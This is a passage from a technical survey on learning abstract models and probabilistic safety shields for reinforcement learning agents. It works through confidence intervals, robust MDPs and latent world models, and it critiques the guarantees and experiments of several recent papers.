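upper limit = the 1 − τ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

All the intervals have to be correct at once. If there are ψ intervals and each is wrong with probability at most τ, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most ψτ, even if their errors are dependent. For an overall confidence of 0.95, the designer sets τ = 0.05/ψ.

In the warehouse quotient, suppose the designer knows which transitions are possible. Five of these transitions have uncertain probabilities, three on the long route and two on the ledge, so τ = 0.01. Suppose also that 1,000 samples of the long route match the true proportions exactly.

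| Outcome of the long route | Samples | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| aisle | 400 | 0.360 to 0.441 |
| depot | 570 | 0.529 to 0.610 |
| fall | 30 | 0.0179 to 0.0468 |

The adversary picks 0.0468 for a fall and 0.529 for the depot, which leaves about 0.424 for the aisle. The worst-case risk of always taking the long route is 0.0468 / (0.0468 + 0.529), or about 0.081, and the short route has a higher worst-case risk. The earlier risk limit of 0.08 therefore cannot be guaranteed, although the true risk is 0.05 and the point estimate happens to be exactly right. With 10,000 samples in the same proportions, the worst-case risk falls to about 0.059, and the designer can construct the shield.

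Dividing the confidence over many transitions makes τ small, but the intervals widen slowly as τ shrinks. One of the paper's test environments is a grid with 225 states and five actions. If any state might lead to any other, there are 225² × 5 = 253,125 possible transitions, and τ is about 0.0000002. For a transition that never occurs in 1,000 samples, the upper limit is then about 0.016, compared with about 0.0037 if this were the only transition and τ were 0.05.

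### Transitions that never appear in the data

For a transition with no observations in n samples, the upper limit on its probability is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n). This is positive for every n, so the data alone never exclude a transition. Over an unlimited horizon, this can make the learned model useless. Suppose the designer doesn't know that the warehouse depot is safe, and the robot stays there in all 1,000 samples. With τ = 0.01, the robust MDP still allows a fall from the depot with probability up to 0.0053 at each step, so the depot's worst-case risk is 1. More samples reduce the limit per step, but the worst-case risk remains 1. Over only 100 steps, the worst-case risk is about 0.41 with 1,000 samples and 0.0005 with a million.

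Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two ways around this. The designer may know the graph, or may assume that every possible transition has probability at least p_min. Under the second assumption, they add up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the transitions observed from a state under an action. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains for any other transition, so the model can exclude the rest at the stated confidence.

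With p_min = 0.01 and τ = 0.01, a state that always leads to the same successor passes this test after 528 samples. Actions with several outcomes need far more, because the gaps between the estimated probabilities and their lower limits add up. For the long route, the lower limits after 1,000 samples sum to only 0.907, so a missing transition could have probability up to 0.093. The sum exceeds 0.99 only after about 90,000 samples.

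This test is cautious, as a direct calculation shows. A transition with probability 0.01 is absent from 1,000 samples with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. At most 100 transitions from the same state and action can have a probability of 0.01 or more, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most about 0.004. A designer could reserve part of the overall confidence for this calculation and learn the graph from fewer samples.

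Either way, the conclusion depends on p_min, which can't be confirmed from the data. A hazard with probability 0.001 has a 0.37 probability of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If the designer assumed a p_min of 0.01, the learned graph may then omit the hazard, which can make the unbounded risk wrong by as much as 1.

### Why the learned shield is safe

Theorem 3 of the 2026 paper states that if the learned sets contain the true quotient's probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield has a risk of at most p in the true system. The learned model describes only cells, but the agent acts in concrete states, so the earlier safety proof for robust MDPs doesn't apply directly. The proof of Theorem 3 therefore constructs a robust MDP on the concrete states, called the lift.

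As in the hitting-time argument, the lift divides each learned cell probability among the cell's members in the system's true proportions. For example, the long route from the aisle with a red parcel has probability 0.30 of leading back to the aisle with a red parcel and 0.10 of leading back with a blue one. If a learned distribution gives the aisle probability 0.36, the lift assigns 0.27 to red and 0.09 to blue. If the true system never enters a cell from the given state and action, the lift assigns the cell's whole probability to one fixed member.

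Adding up the probabilities in each cell gives back the learned distribution, so α is an exact abstraction of the lift, and the learned model is the lift's quotient. By the earlier theorem, the shield is safe in the lift against every adversary. One adversary always picks the true cell probabilities, and dividing these among the states in each cell in the true proportions reproduces the true system, so the shield is safe in the true system too. Only the proof uses the true proportions, so nobody needs to know them.

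The 95% confidence level applies to the sampling of the data. If many engineers repeated the procedure with fresh samples, at least 95% of them would obtain sets that contain the true model, and for them the risk would be at most p. For p = 0.05, the chance of a violation, counting both the data and the run, is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. For p = 0.001, it is at most about 0.051, nearly all of which comes from the 5% chance that the set misses the true model. A strict risk limit therefore requires a higher confidence level. In the grid example, raising the confidence from 0.95 to 0.9999 increases the upper limit for an unobserved transition by less than 40%.

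If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the guarantee holds for every policy that obeys the shield and for every safety formula over the same labels. An engineer can therefore try several formulas or retrain the agent without collecting new samples or lowering the confidence level.

### What estimation costs in reward

Theorem 4 bounds the return the agent loses compared with the best safe policy. It assumes that the system is conditionally deterministic and that some policy has a worst-case risk of at most p − κ in the learned model, for a positive margin κ. The one-step error η is now the largest distance between the true probabilities and any distribution in the learned sets.

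For an undiscounted return between −B and B, the learned model must also preserve the graph. The loss is then at most 2B times the sum of the certificate term from the section on shields and the mismatch term ηH / (κ + ηH), where H is an upper bound on the expected hitting time.

With a discount factor γ and rewards between −Z and Z, the loss is at most 2Z/(1 − γ) times

certificate term + γ^T + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ),

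where Δ is the largest difference between the learned and the true risk values. The number of steps T comes from the proof, in which the agent follows the policy it wants for T steps and then switches to the safest policy of the learned model. Before the switch, the true and modelled runs diverge with probability at most Tη. After it, the learned risk exceeds the true least risk by at most Δ. The switch costs at most γ^T of the range of possible returns, because rewards after step T carry little weight.

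The bound holds for every T, so one can choose the T that minimizes it. For γ = 0.9, η = 0.0001, κ = 0.05, Δ = 0.001 and an exact certificate, the sum is about 0.39 for T = 10, 0.106 for T = 39 and 0.18 for T = 100. It is larger at T = 10 because switching early gives up reward that the agent could have earned safely, and at T = 100 because more model error accumulates before the switch.

All these terms limit lost return, not added risk. Suppose the warehouse has no parcels, so that its four states are the whole system, and let p = 0.1. With samples in the true proportions and an exact certificate, the undiscounted theorem bounds the agent's loss at about 81% of the range of possible returns after 1,000 samples per action, 38% after 10,000 and 5% after a million. The risk is at most 0.1 in all three cases, with the same confidence of 0.95.

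### Testing the abstraction map

Both theorems assume that α is exact, and the confidence of 0.95 doesn't cover this assumption. If α isn't exact, more data can make the model more misleading. Suppose half the states in a cell fail with probability 0.01 and the other half with probability 0.05, and an engineer pools 5,000 samples from each half. About 300 of the 10,000 samples fail, and for τ = 0.01 the interval runs from about 0.026 to 0.035, which contains neither true probability.

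An engineer who can sample concrete states can compare members of the same cell. If their intervals for some transition don't overlap, the abstraction is not exact, at the chosen confidence. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the abstraction is exact, because if the red and blue aisle states each lead to 30 falls in 1,000 samples, their true probabilities could still differ by almost 0.03. The engineer can allow for this by giving each transition the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit found among the members, as in the interval abstractions described earlier. The guarantee then holds even if the members differ, but it covers only the members that the engineer sampled.

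This is impractical for large cells, such as those in PAC-MAN, where up to 2²⁸ coin arrangements share a cell. If 300 randomly chosen members show no deviation, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the members deviate detectably. But an agent that seeks reward may spend most of its time in those members.

Another test needs only abstract data. In an exact abstraction, the next cell depends on the current cell and the action, but not on earlier cells. If the failure rate in a cell depends on earlier cells, the abstraction is not exact. This test can miss differences that the earlier cells don't reveal.

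Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that a simulator of the abstract model is enough for their method. Neither test works on data from such a simulator, because it has already merged the states and its output can't show whether merging them was correct. The evidence must then come from the system's design. For example, an engineer could check that the code that moves the ghosts never reads the positions of the coins.

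### The 2026 experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method in three environments, with two variants of each.

| Environment | Requirement | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| media streaming | use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| media streaming, alternative | keep the danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| grid with bombs | never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 |
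| grid with bombs, alternative | after a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for another step | 0.99 |
| PAC-MAN | never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| slippery PAC-MAN | never meet the ghost | 0.5 |

They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and set the overall confidence to 0.95. The grid has 1,125 such pairs, so the largest sample size requires 22.5 million simulated steps before training begins.

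They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and another treated maximum-likelihood estimates as the true probabilities. The other two used the learned robust MDP, one with the graph known and the other with the graph learned from an assumed minimum probability. Each result is an average over three random seeds, with 15 evaluation episodes.

The maximum-likelihood shield often earned a high reward, but with small and moderate samples it frequently fell short of the required safety probability. The two robust shields met the requirement whenever the researchers could construct them. With too few samples, the researchers sometimes couldn't, for example in slippery PAC-MAN, because even the safest policy had too high a worst-case risk. Learning the graph also required a minimum number of samples. With small samples, the robust shields were much safer than necessary and earned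 less reward. As the samples grew, their results approached those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

The rewards also reflect a simplification in the software. The software starts from the certificate and adds the same margin, the largest the shield permits, to every next state's budget, rather than letting the agent propose a separate budget for each. The agent therefore can't save its whole budget for one branch, even with perfect data.

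Fifteen episodes are too few to confirm a high probability of safety. If all 15 are safe, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of safety runs from 0.78 to 1. A policy that is safe with probability 0.9, which violates the PAC-MAN requirement, still completes 15 episodes without an accident about 21% of the time. Confirming a probability of 0.95 takes at least 72 episodes without a violation, and 0.99 takes at least 368. Pooling the three seeds gives 45 episodes, which is still too few, and combines results from different policies.

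The same noise affects the results against the maximum-likelihood shield. A policy that is safe with probability exactly 0.95 has a 54% chance of at least one accident in 15 episodes, and a single accident lowers its measured safety to 0.933. Shortfalls at several sample sizes are stronger evidence than a shortfall at one. The episodes are more informative for the four requirements of 0.5, since 12 safe episodes out of 15 are enough to put the whole interval above 0.5. For the two stricter requirements, the case for the robust shields rests mainly on Theorem 3.

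### What the designer must already know

Three other papers from 2026 also build shields from probability intervals, but start from different information. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a fixed set of recorded runs. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent collects the data while it trains. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) assumes that the transition probabilities are known and instead estimates the errors of the agent's perception.

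| Paper | Known in advance | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | an exact abstraction, and either the graph or a minimum probability | a simulator that can start in any state |
| Galesloot and colleagues | the graph, the unsafe states and the target states | recorded runs of an existing policy |
| Brorholt and colleagues | the graph and the safe states | the agent's own training runs |
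| Scarbro and Mangal | all transition probabilities | sensor readings labelled with the true state |

With recorded data, the engineer can't request more samples of a rare action. Galesloot and colleagues use intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which extend √(ln(2/τ) / 2n) on either side of an estimate. They chose these for simplicity and note that tighter ones may exist. For 30 falls in 1,000 samples and τ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.051, so the upper limit is 0.081 instead of the Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.047. The Hoeffding margin is the same for rare and common outcomes, which is a drawback when estimating the probability of a rare failure.

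Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but the paper centres its intervals on an estimate smoothed towards equal probabilities, which can move an interval away from the true probability. Suppose a state has two successors, and a transition with true probability 0.95 occurs in 80 of 100 samples. For τ = 0.01, the interval around the observed frequency extends up to 0.963 and contains 0.95. With the strongest smoothing used in the paper, the estimate is about 0.754 and the interval ends at 0.917, below 0.95. For small samples, the intervals would need to be wider to achieve the stated confidence.

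Their shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still reach a target safely with a probability above 1 − θ. It ignores risks already taken, so in the earlier example with four states in a row, a θ just above 0.1 would allow the risky action every time, for a total risk of about 0.34. The guarantee applies to each allowed action but not to the whole run. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one, and the guarantee no longer applies.

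Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With little data, the shielded methods generally got more reward than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a PAC-MAN maze with about 118,000 states, the average reward of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs, for every amount of data. These results measure reward, with penalties for unsafe states, so they don't directly give the probability of an accident.

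When the agent collects its own data, a strict shield can prevent it from learning that an action is safe. The shield forbids the action because its interval is wide, and the interval stays wide because the agent never tries the action. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose among all actions at random, so training is not guaranteed to be safe. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five environments.

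They compare point estimates with two kinds of interval, and only the Hoeffding intervals have a guarantee for finite data. The confidence of 0.9 applies to each set of intervals separately. If the agent trains for 10,000 episodes and updates the model every 1,000, it uses nine sets estimated from data, and the chance that at least one of them fails to contain the true values could be as high as 0.9. A guarantee for the whole of training would require dividing the allowed error probability of 0.1 among the updates as well.

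Their default method uses intervals without a finite-data guarantee and looks 100 steps ahead. In an environment where the agent must avoid falling into a gravity well, the final policy had an accident in 3.9% of episodes, compared with 99.2% without a shield. In another, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the shield allowed the risky road, and the final policy failed with probability 0.401. With a horizon of 100, the final policy failed with probability 0. The researchers computed these probabilities with the model checker PRISM, which avoids the noise of estimating them from a few test episodes.

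Planning for the worst case didn't always produce safer policies. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent first found an imperfect route and gathered data on it. The shield then favoured this route over safer but unexplored ones because their intervals were wide. The final policy had a risk of about 8%, above the 5% threshold, because the shield mostly had to fall back on the actions closest in safety to the safest one.

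**Imperfect perception.** Scarbro and Mangal consider agents that can't observe their state directly, such as a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. Their model is an interval POMDP, a partially observable MDP in which the probability of each observation in each state lies within an interval. They compute these as Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals from labelled data on how often the network reports each observation in each true state. They reject the narrower Wilson intervals because these can contain the true probability less often than their stated confidence level, especially when that probability is near 0 or 1.

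The shield tracks every belief (probability distribution over the true state) that is consistent with the intervals and the observations so far. It allows an action only if the action is safe with high enough probability under every such belief. In the paper's two-state example, the agent is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then outputs an observation whose probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is now between 0.538 and 0.871. The shield would therefore allow an action that is safe only in state 1 at a required probability of 0.5, but not at 0.6.

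Computing the exact set of beliefs eventually takes too much computation, so the shield uses a larger set that is easier to describe. The shield remains safe but is stricter than necessary, and the method still doesn't scale to the largest models in the experiments. A version based on sampled beliefs needs less computation and scales to those models, but it lacks the safety guarantee.

The intervals describe each true state separately, so they remain valid if a new controller visits some states more often than the old one did. Different conditions, such as poor light, can change the error rates, and the guarantee then holds only if the new rates lie within the intervals.

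## Abstract models learned by neural networks

When states are camera images or long lists of measurements, a designer often can't tell which states belong in the same cell. A neural network can learn both the abstraction map and the abstract model from data. A learned map isn't guaranteed to be exact, so the safety theorem of the previous section doesn't apply. Researchers can still measure how well the learned model predicts the system along runs of a particular policy.

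### Latent models

A latent model has two trained components. The encoder maps each concrete state to a latent state, so it serves as α. The transition function gives the probability of each next latent state for a given latent state and action, so it corresponds to the quotient model's transition probabilities. Most latent models also predict the reward.

Gelada et al. (2019) trained an abstract model, called a DeepMDP, by minimising errors in the predicted reward and in the predicted distribution over next latent states. They proved that small losses on these two predictions guarantee a good representation of the states and a good model of the environment. On Atari games, agents that learned a DeepMDP as an auxiliary task performed much better than agents without a model.

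The latent states in Gelada and colleagues' models are continuous vectors, but a model checker needs a finite model. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) therefore uses binary codes as latent states. It also allows random transitions, whereas Gelada and colleagues assumed a deterministic environment so that neural networks could approximate and minimise the losses. If the actions are continuous, the model also learns a finite set of latent actions and a function that translates each one into a concrete action.

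### The reward loss and the transition loss

Fix a policy that chooses its actions from the code alone, and let μ(s) be the long-run fraction of time it spends in state s. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the true and predicted rewards. The transition loss L_P is the average total variation distance between the true row of s under a and the row the model gives for α(s) and a. Both averages are over the states and actions the policy encounters. The one-step error η is the maximum of the same distance, so a model can have a small L_P and a large η.

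The earlier discounted bound has a counterpart for L_P. Let e(s) be the difference between the true discounted risk of s and the model's discounted risk of α(s), under the fixed policy. As in the earlier induction, e(s) is at most γ times the sum of two terms, the expected value of e at the next state and the distance between the two rows at s. Now average over μ. If the current state is distributed according to μ, so is the next state, and the average ē therefore satisfies ē ≤ γ(ē + L_P). Hence

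ē ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

For L_P = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the average error is at most 0.099. The earlier bound for η = 0.001 is also 0.099, but it holds for every state.

For a discounted return with rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, the same argument gives an average error of at most

L_R / (1 − γ) + γL_P / (1 − γ)².

The transition term has the same extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) as in the simulation lemma. Delgrange and colleagues show that the average bisimulation distance between a state and its code is at most (L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ). This distance bounds the differences in a whole family of discounted properties.

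### Estimating the losses from samples

The losses are averages, so an engineer can estimate them by running the policy. Delgrange and colleagues give estimates that are within a chosen error of the true losses, with a chosen confidence.

The reward loss is easy to estimate because every sampled transition includes the true reward. The transition loss L_P is harder to estimate because each sample contains only one next state, not the whole distribution. One simple method averages, over the samples, one minus the probability that the model gave to the code that came next. The expected value of this average is an upper bound on L_P, but it can be far too high when the system is random. If the next code depends on a fair coin flip and the model is exactly right, L_P is 0 but the bound is 0.5.

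The factor 1/(1 − γ) also multiplies the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality shows that with about 15,000 independent samples, the true average exceeds the estimate by at most 0.01, with 95% confidence. For γ = 0.99, this margin alone adds 0.99 to the bound on the discounted risk. Reducing that 0.99 to 0.01 takes about 147 million samples.

### A verification experiment from 2023

The 2021 method trains a variational autoencoder, which learns codes by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of recorded runs. This training is prone to posterior collapse, in which the encoder maps every state to the same code. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces this objective with one that contains both losses directly.

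Their method starts with a policy already trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. While this policy runs, the encoder, the transition function and a decoder learn to reproduce its transitions. A second policy, called the distilled policy, learns to imitate the original from the codes alone. The objective penalises any difference between the original policy's long-run behaviour in the environment and the distilled policy's long-run behaviour in the latent model. This approach distilled policies up to ten times faster than the 2021 method.

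Delgrange and colleagues then computed the discounted probability (γ = 0.99) that the distilled policy fails before the end of an episode. In CartPole and LunarLander, failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle. In the other three tasks, it means not reaching the goal or not staying in the safe region.

| Task | Latent states | Upper bound on L_P | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
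| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 |

These losses are too large for the bound to be informative. Even for LunarLander, the bound is 99 × 0.131, or about 13, while two probabilities can differ by at most 1. For the bound to guarantee an average error of at most 0.05, L_P would have to be about 0.0005 or less. The reported losses are upper bounds, so the true losses may be smaller. The distilled policies also earned about as much reward as the originals in the original environments. This is evidence that the codes keep the information the policy needs, but it doesn't test the computed failure probabilities.

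### Rarely visited states

Suppose a robot spends 0.1% of its time on wet floors, where it always falls in the next step. The encoder gives wet and dry floors the same code, and the model predicts no falls. If the model is otherwise exact, L_P is only 0.001. On a wet floor, however, the true discounted risk is 0.99 and the model's is 0.

Delgrange and colleagues give a second bound that covers individual states. The average error ē is a sum of non-negative terms μ(s)e(s), so no single e(s) can exceed ē/μ(s). By the triangle inequality, the distance between two states s and t with the same code is at most

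(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ) × (1/μ(s) + 1/μ(t)).

For the wet floor, 1/μ(s) is 1,000, which makes the bound too loose to be informative. The guarantee still holds for rare states, but it is informative there only if the losses are extremely small. The practical argument for using average losses is that anyone who can run the policy can measure them, whereas measuring a maximum over all states is often infeasible.

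The same problem affects the initial state, where safety claims usually start. If episodes last 200 steps on average and always begin in the same state, that state has μ = 1/200, and an average error of 0.099 becomes a bound of 19.8. The earlier coupling argument gives a much tighter bound, provided that the code records when an episode ends. The probability that the system and the model separate during an episode is at most the expected sum of the row distances along the way, which is 200 × L_P. For L_P = 0.001, the model's undiscounted probability of failure within an episode is therefore wrong by at most 0.2.

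### A change of policy

Both losses depend on the policy that generated the data, so an engineer has to estimate them again after any retraining. Delgrange and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the distilled policy, so an engineer who verifies that policy must deploy it instead of the original network.

This guarantee is much narrower than the one for shields built from confidence sets, which covers every policy that the shield allows. A shield has to assess actions that the current policy rarely takes, and L_P contains little information about those. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in the central corridor of a warehouse. The robot discovers a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward, and the world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot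 has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

One remedy is to limit how much the policy changes at a time. If no state-action pair becomes more than c times as frequent, L_P can grow by at most a factor of c. If a robot used to take the shortcut once in a thousand opportunities and now always takes it, the state-action pairs there can become a thousand times as frequent.

*Deep SPI* (2025), by Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, develops this idea for neural networks. Each update must stay within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy, and training minimises reward and transition losses. The paper proves that the policy then improves monotonically and converges. On Atari games, the resulting algorithm was competitive with PPO and often better. However, "safe" in "safe policy improvement" means that the return doesn't fall, and the risk of accidents may still rise. *Deep SPI* names shielding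 and other forms of safe reinforcement learning as future uses of its world models.

### Late failures and restarts

Discounting gives late failures less weight, so CartPole's value of 0.032 for γ = 0.99 could come from a policy that fails immediately with probability 0.032 or, in a task without a time limit, from one that always fails after about 343 steps.

Delgrange and colleagues point out that the discounted probability approaches the true probability as γ approaches 1, but the bound then grows without limit. Delgrange also defends discounting on the grounds that learning to satisfy general LTL formulas is intractable, whereas an agent can learn to satisfy formulas in certain discounted logics to a chosen accuracy and confidence. These logics can still express much of what LTL can.

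The long-run distribution μ is a problem when failure is permanent, because a robot that has fallen for good spends all its remaining time in the fallen state. The 2021 and 2023 papers therefore assume that the system is ergodic, which means that every policy settles into one long-run distribution whatever the starting state. The papers argue that this assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because training takes place in episodes and the environment restarts after each failure. Without the assumption, their guarantees cover only the closed regions in which runs end up.

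### Labels in the code

If the encoder gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same code, no transition function can correct the error. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by reserving some bits of the code for the labels and copying the true labels into them, so the encoder chooses only the remaining bits. The labels must come from an outside source, such as a simulator that reports collisions.

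The transition function must then predict these bits correctly, and predicting each one separately can fail. In an example from the 2023 paper, the first bit means "goal" and the second "unsafe". From the initial state, the system moves to the goal or to an unsafe state, each with probability 1/2. A model that predicts each bit separately gets both probabilities right, but it also gives probability 1/4 to codes that are both goal and unsafe, and 1/4 to codes that are neither. Delgrange and colleagues therefore predict the bits one after another, each conditional on the earlier ones.

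### Sampling futures in a world model

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a shield that checks each action when the agent proposes it, instead of verifying a latent model in advance. The shield uses DreamerV3, a world model that encodes images and predicts how the encodings change over time, to simulate 512 continuations in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its usual policy. If at least 99% of them are safe, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action. The shield is meant to keep the probability of a violation within the next 30 steps to at most 0.1.

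The theorem behind the method assumes that the total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions is at most ε/n at every state. If the shield also samples at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) continuations, the fraction of safe ones is within ε of the true probability of staying safe for n steps, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The condition ε/n is slightly too weak. With that many samples, the sampling error can be as large as ε/2, which leaves only ε/2 for the model's error, so the finite-horizon bound requires a one-step distance of at most ε/(2n). For example, if n = 1, the system fails with probability 0.5 + ε and the model fails with probability 0.5, then the condition holds, but the error exceeds ε in about half of all samples. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli,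 2024), the extension to continuous states, avoids this problem by limiting the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, to ε²/(2n²). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most ε/(2n).

In the experiments, ε is 0.09 and the horizon is 30 steps, so the model's one-step error would have to be at most 0.0015 in every state. With 512 samples, the formula gives a confidence of only about 0.75 for each check. A confidence of 0.95 would take 911 samples. The simulations stop after 15 steps, and trained critics estimate the cost of the remaining steps, so the guarantee also depends on the critics' accuracy.

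Even if every condition holds, the bound covers only a fixed policy, from the current state, for a limited number of steps. It does not cover the backup policy that takes over when the shield rejects an action. It also does not limit the total risk of a long run, because each check starts over.

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their assumption is strong because it covers every state, and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states relevant to safety. They also argue that DreamerV3's training objective limits the difference between the true and predicted next states. But training reduces the average difference over recorded data, and the theorem applies only if the difference is small everywhere. For finite models, they calculate how many visits would ensure the required accuracy. In a grid where each of four actions has four possible outcomes, achieving a one-step error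 of 0.0015 with 95% confidence takes about 46 million trials of each action in each state.

In practice, the shield still had large benefits on some games. Over 10 million steps of training on the Atari game KungFuMaster, it reduced violations from 427,476 to 10,936, and the agent's best score rose. On the racing game Enduro, it reduced violations only from 167,933 to 132,147, and Rainbow, an algorithm without a shield, had 108,000. The researchers trained each agent only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They also warn that there are few guarantees early in training, when the model and the backup policy are still poor.

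In the 2024 experiments, simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Without further changes, the agent kept heading for the hazard and the shield kept braking, so the robot made no progress. Goodall and Belardinelli solved this by adding penalties that teach the agent which behavior the shield is meant to prevent. On the easiest task, one version earned slightly less reward than a standard method for learning under constraints, but had about 9,400 violations in a million steps, compared with 25,000 for the standard method.

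### A new environment

All the guarantees so far apply to the environment that produced the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) treats a change of environment as a separate question with its own confidence level. In the systems it considers, a neural network estimates the state from an image, and a controller acts on the estimate. The controller and the physical dynamics are known, so only the perception errors have to be estimated from data.

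The method divides the states and the estimates into cells, collects estimates in every cell, and uses them to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each state. The intervals and the known dynamics define an interval MDP, which a model checker analyses for the worst case. The first theorem states that, with the chosen confidence in the data, the system is safe in the training environment with at least the computed probability.

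For a new environment, the engineer collects fresh data and computes the Bayesian probability that the new error rates still lie within the old intervals. For example, suppose the interval for one error runs from 0.02 to 0.10, and all error rates were equally plausible beforehand. If the error occurs in 5 of 100 new images, the rate lies in the interval with probability 0.93. If it occurs in 15 of 100, the probability is only 0.04. The second theorem transfers the safety result to the new environment with confidence computed in this way.

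Demanding more confidence in the original intervals makes them wider. Wider intervals lower the guaranteed probability of safety, but the new environment is more likely to fall within them.

In one test, an agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it perceived with noise. The guaranteed probability of success from the usual starting point was 0.69, and the agent always succeeded in four test sets from the training environment. The validity confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 for these sets, and 0 for ten environments with strongly biased perception, where the agent succeeded at most about half the time. The test excluded environments with a smaller bias because it was unclear whether they lay outside the model, so it doesn't show how the method handles a moderate shift.

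The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorems require, because all the intervals must be right at once. Peper and colleagues compute a separate validity confidence for each cell and report the median. They reject the minimum because cells with little data make it very low. But the median stays high even if perception fails in almost half of the cells, and these may be the dangerous ones. The waypoint task has 576 cells, and since the method updates each cell independently, a confidence of 0.99 in every cell would give a joint confidence of only about 0.003. The original intervals have a similar problem, because the algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates but not among the true states. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating validation on the states that matter most for the safety result, which would reduce the number of intervals that have to hold.

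### Foundation world models

Delgrange considers existing estimates of abstraction error conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. The 2026 paper proposes that an agent keep estimating its model's error while it learns. Where the estimate is high, the agent would plan fewer steps ahead, collect more data or avoid relying on the model. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the unexplored shortcut as uncertified, whatever reward the model predicts for it.

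This calibration is one of four parts of the proposal. The others are to derive rewards from formal specifications, to verify the policy throughout training, and to let a language model write new world models when the environment changes. If a corridor is blocked, for instance, the language model would write a small program in the input language of a model checker such as PRISM. The checker would test the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. The agent would then plan with the program, gather new observations and repeat the process. Successful checks could also serve as rewards for training the language model.

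A model checker can verify that such a program satisfies a specification, but the program's accuracy as a description of the warehouse has to be tested empirically. The loop therefore still needs a bound on the difference between the program and the system.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It cites earlier work, including the latent models with measured losses and *Deep SPI*, as evidence that the parts are feasible. Delgrange notes that *Deep SPI* doesn't yet offer a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions. The paper also lists obstacles to the language-model loop: generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be too slow, and errors in the abstraction or the specification may grow from one round to the next.
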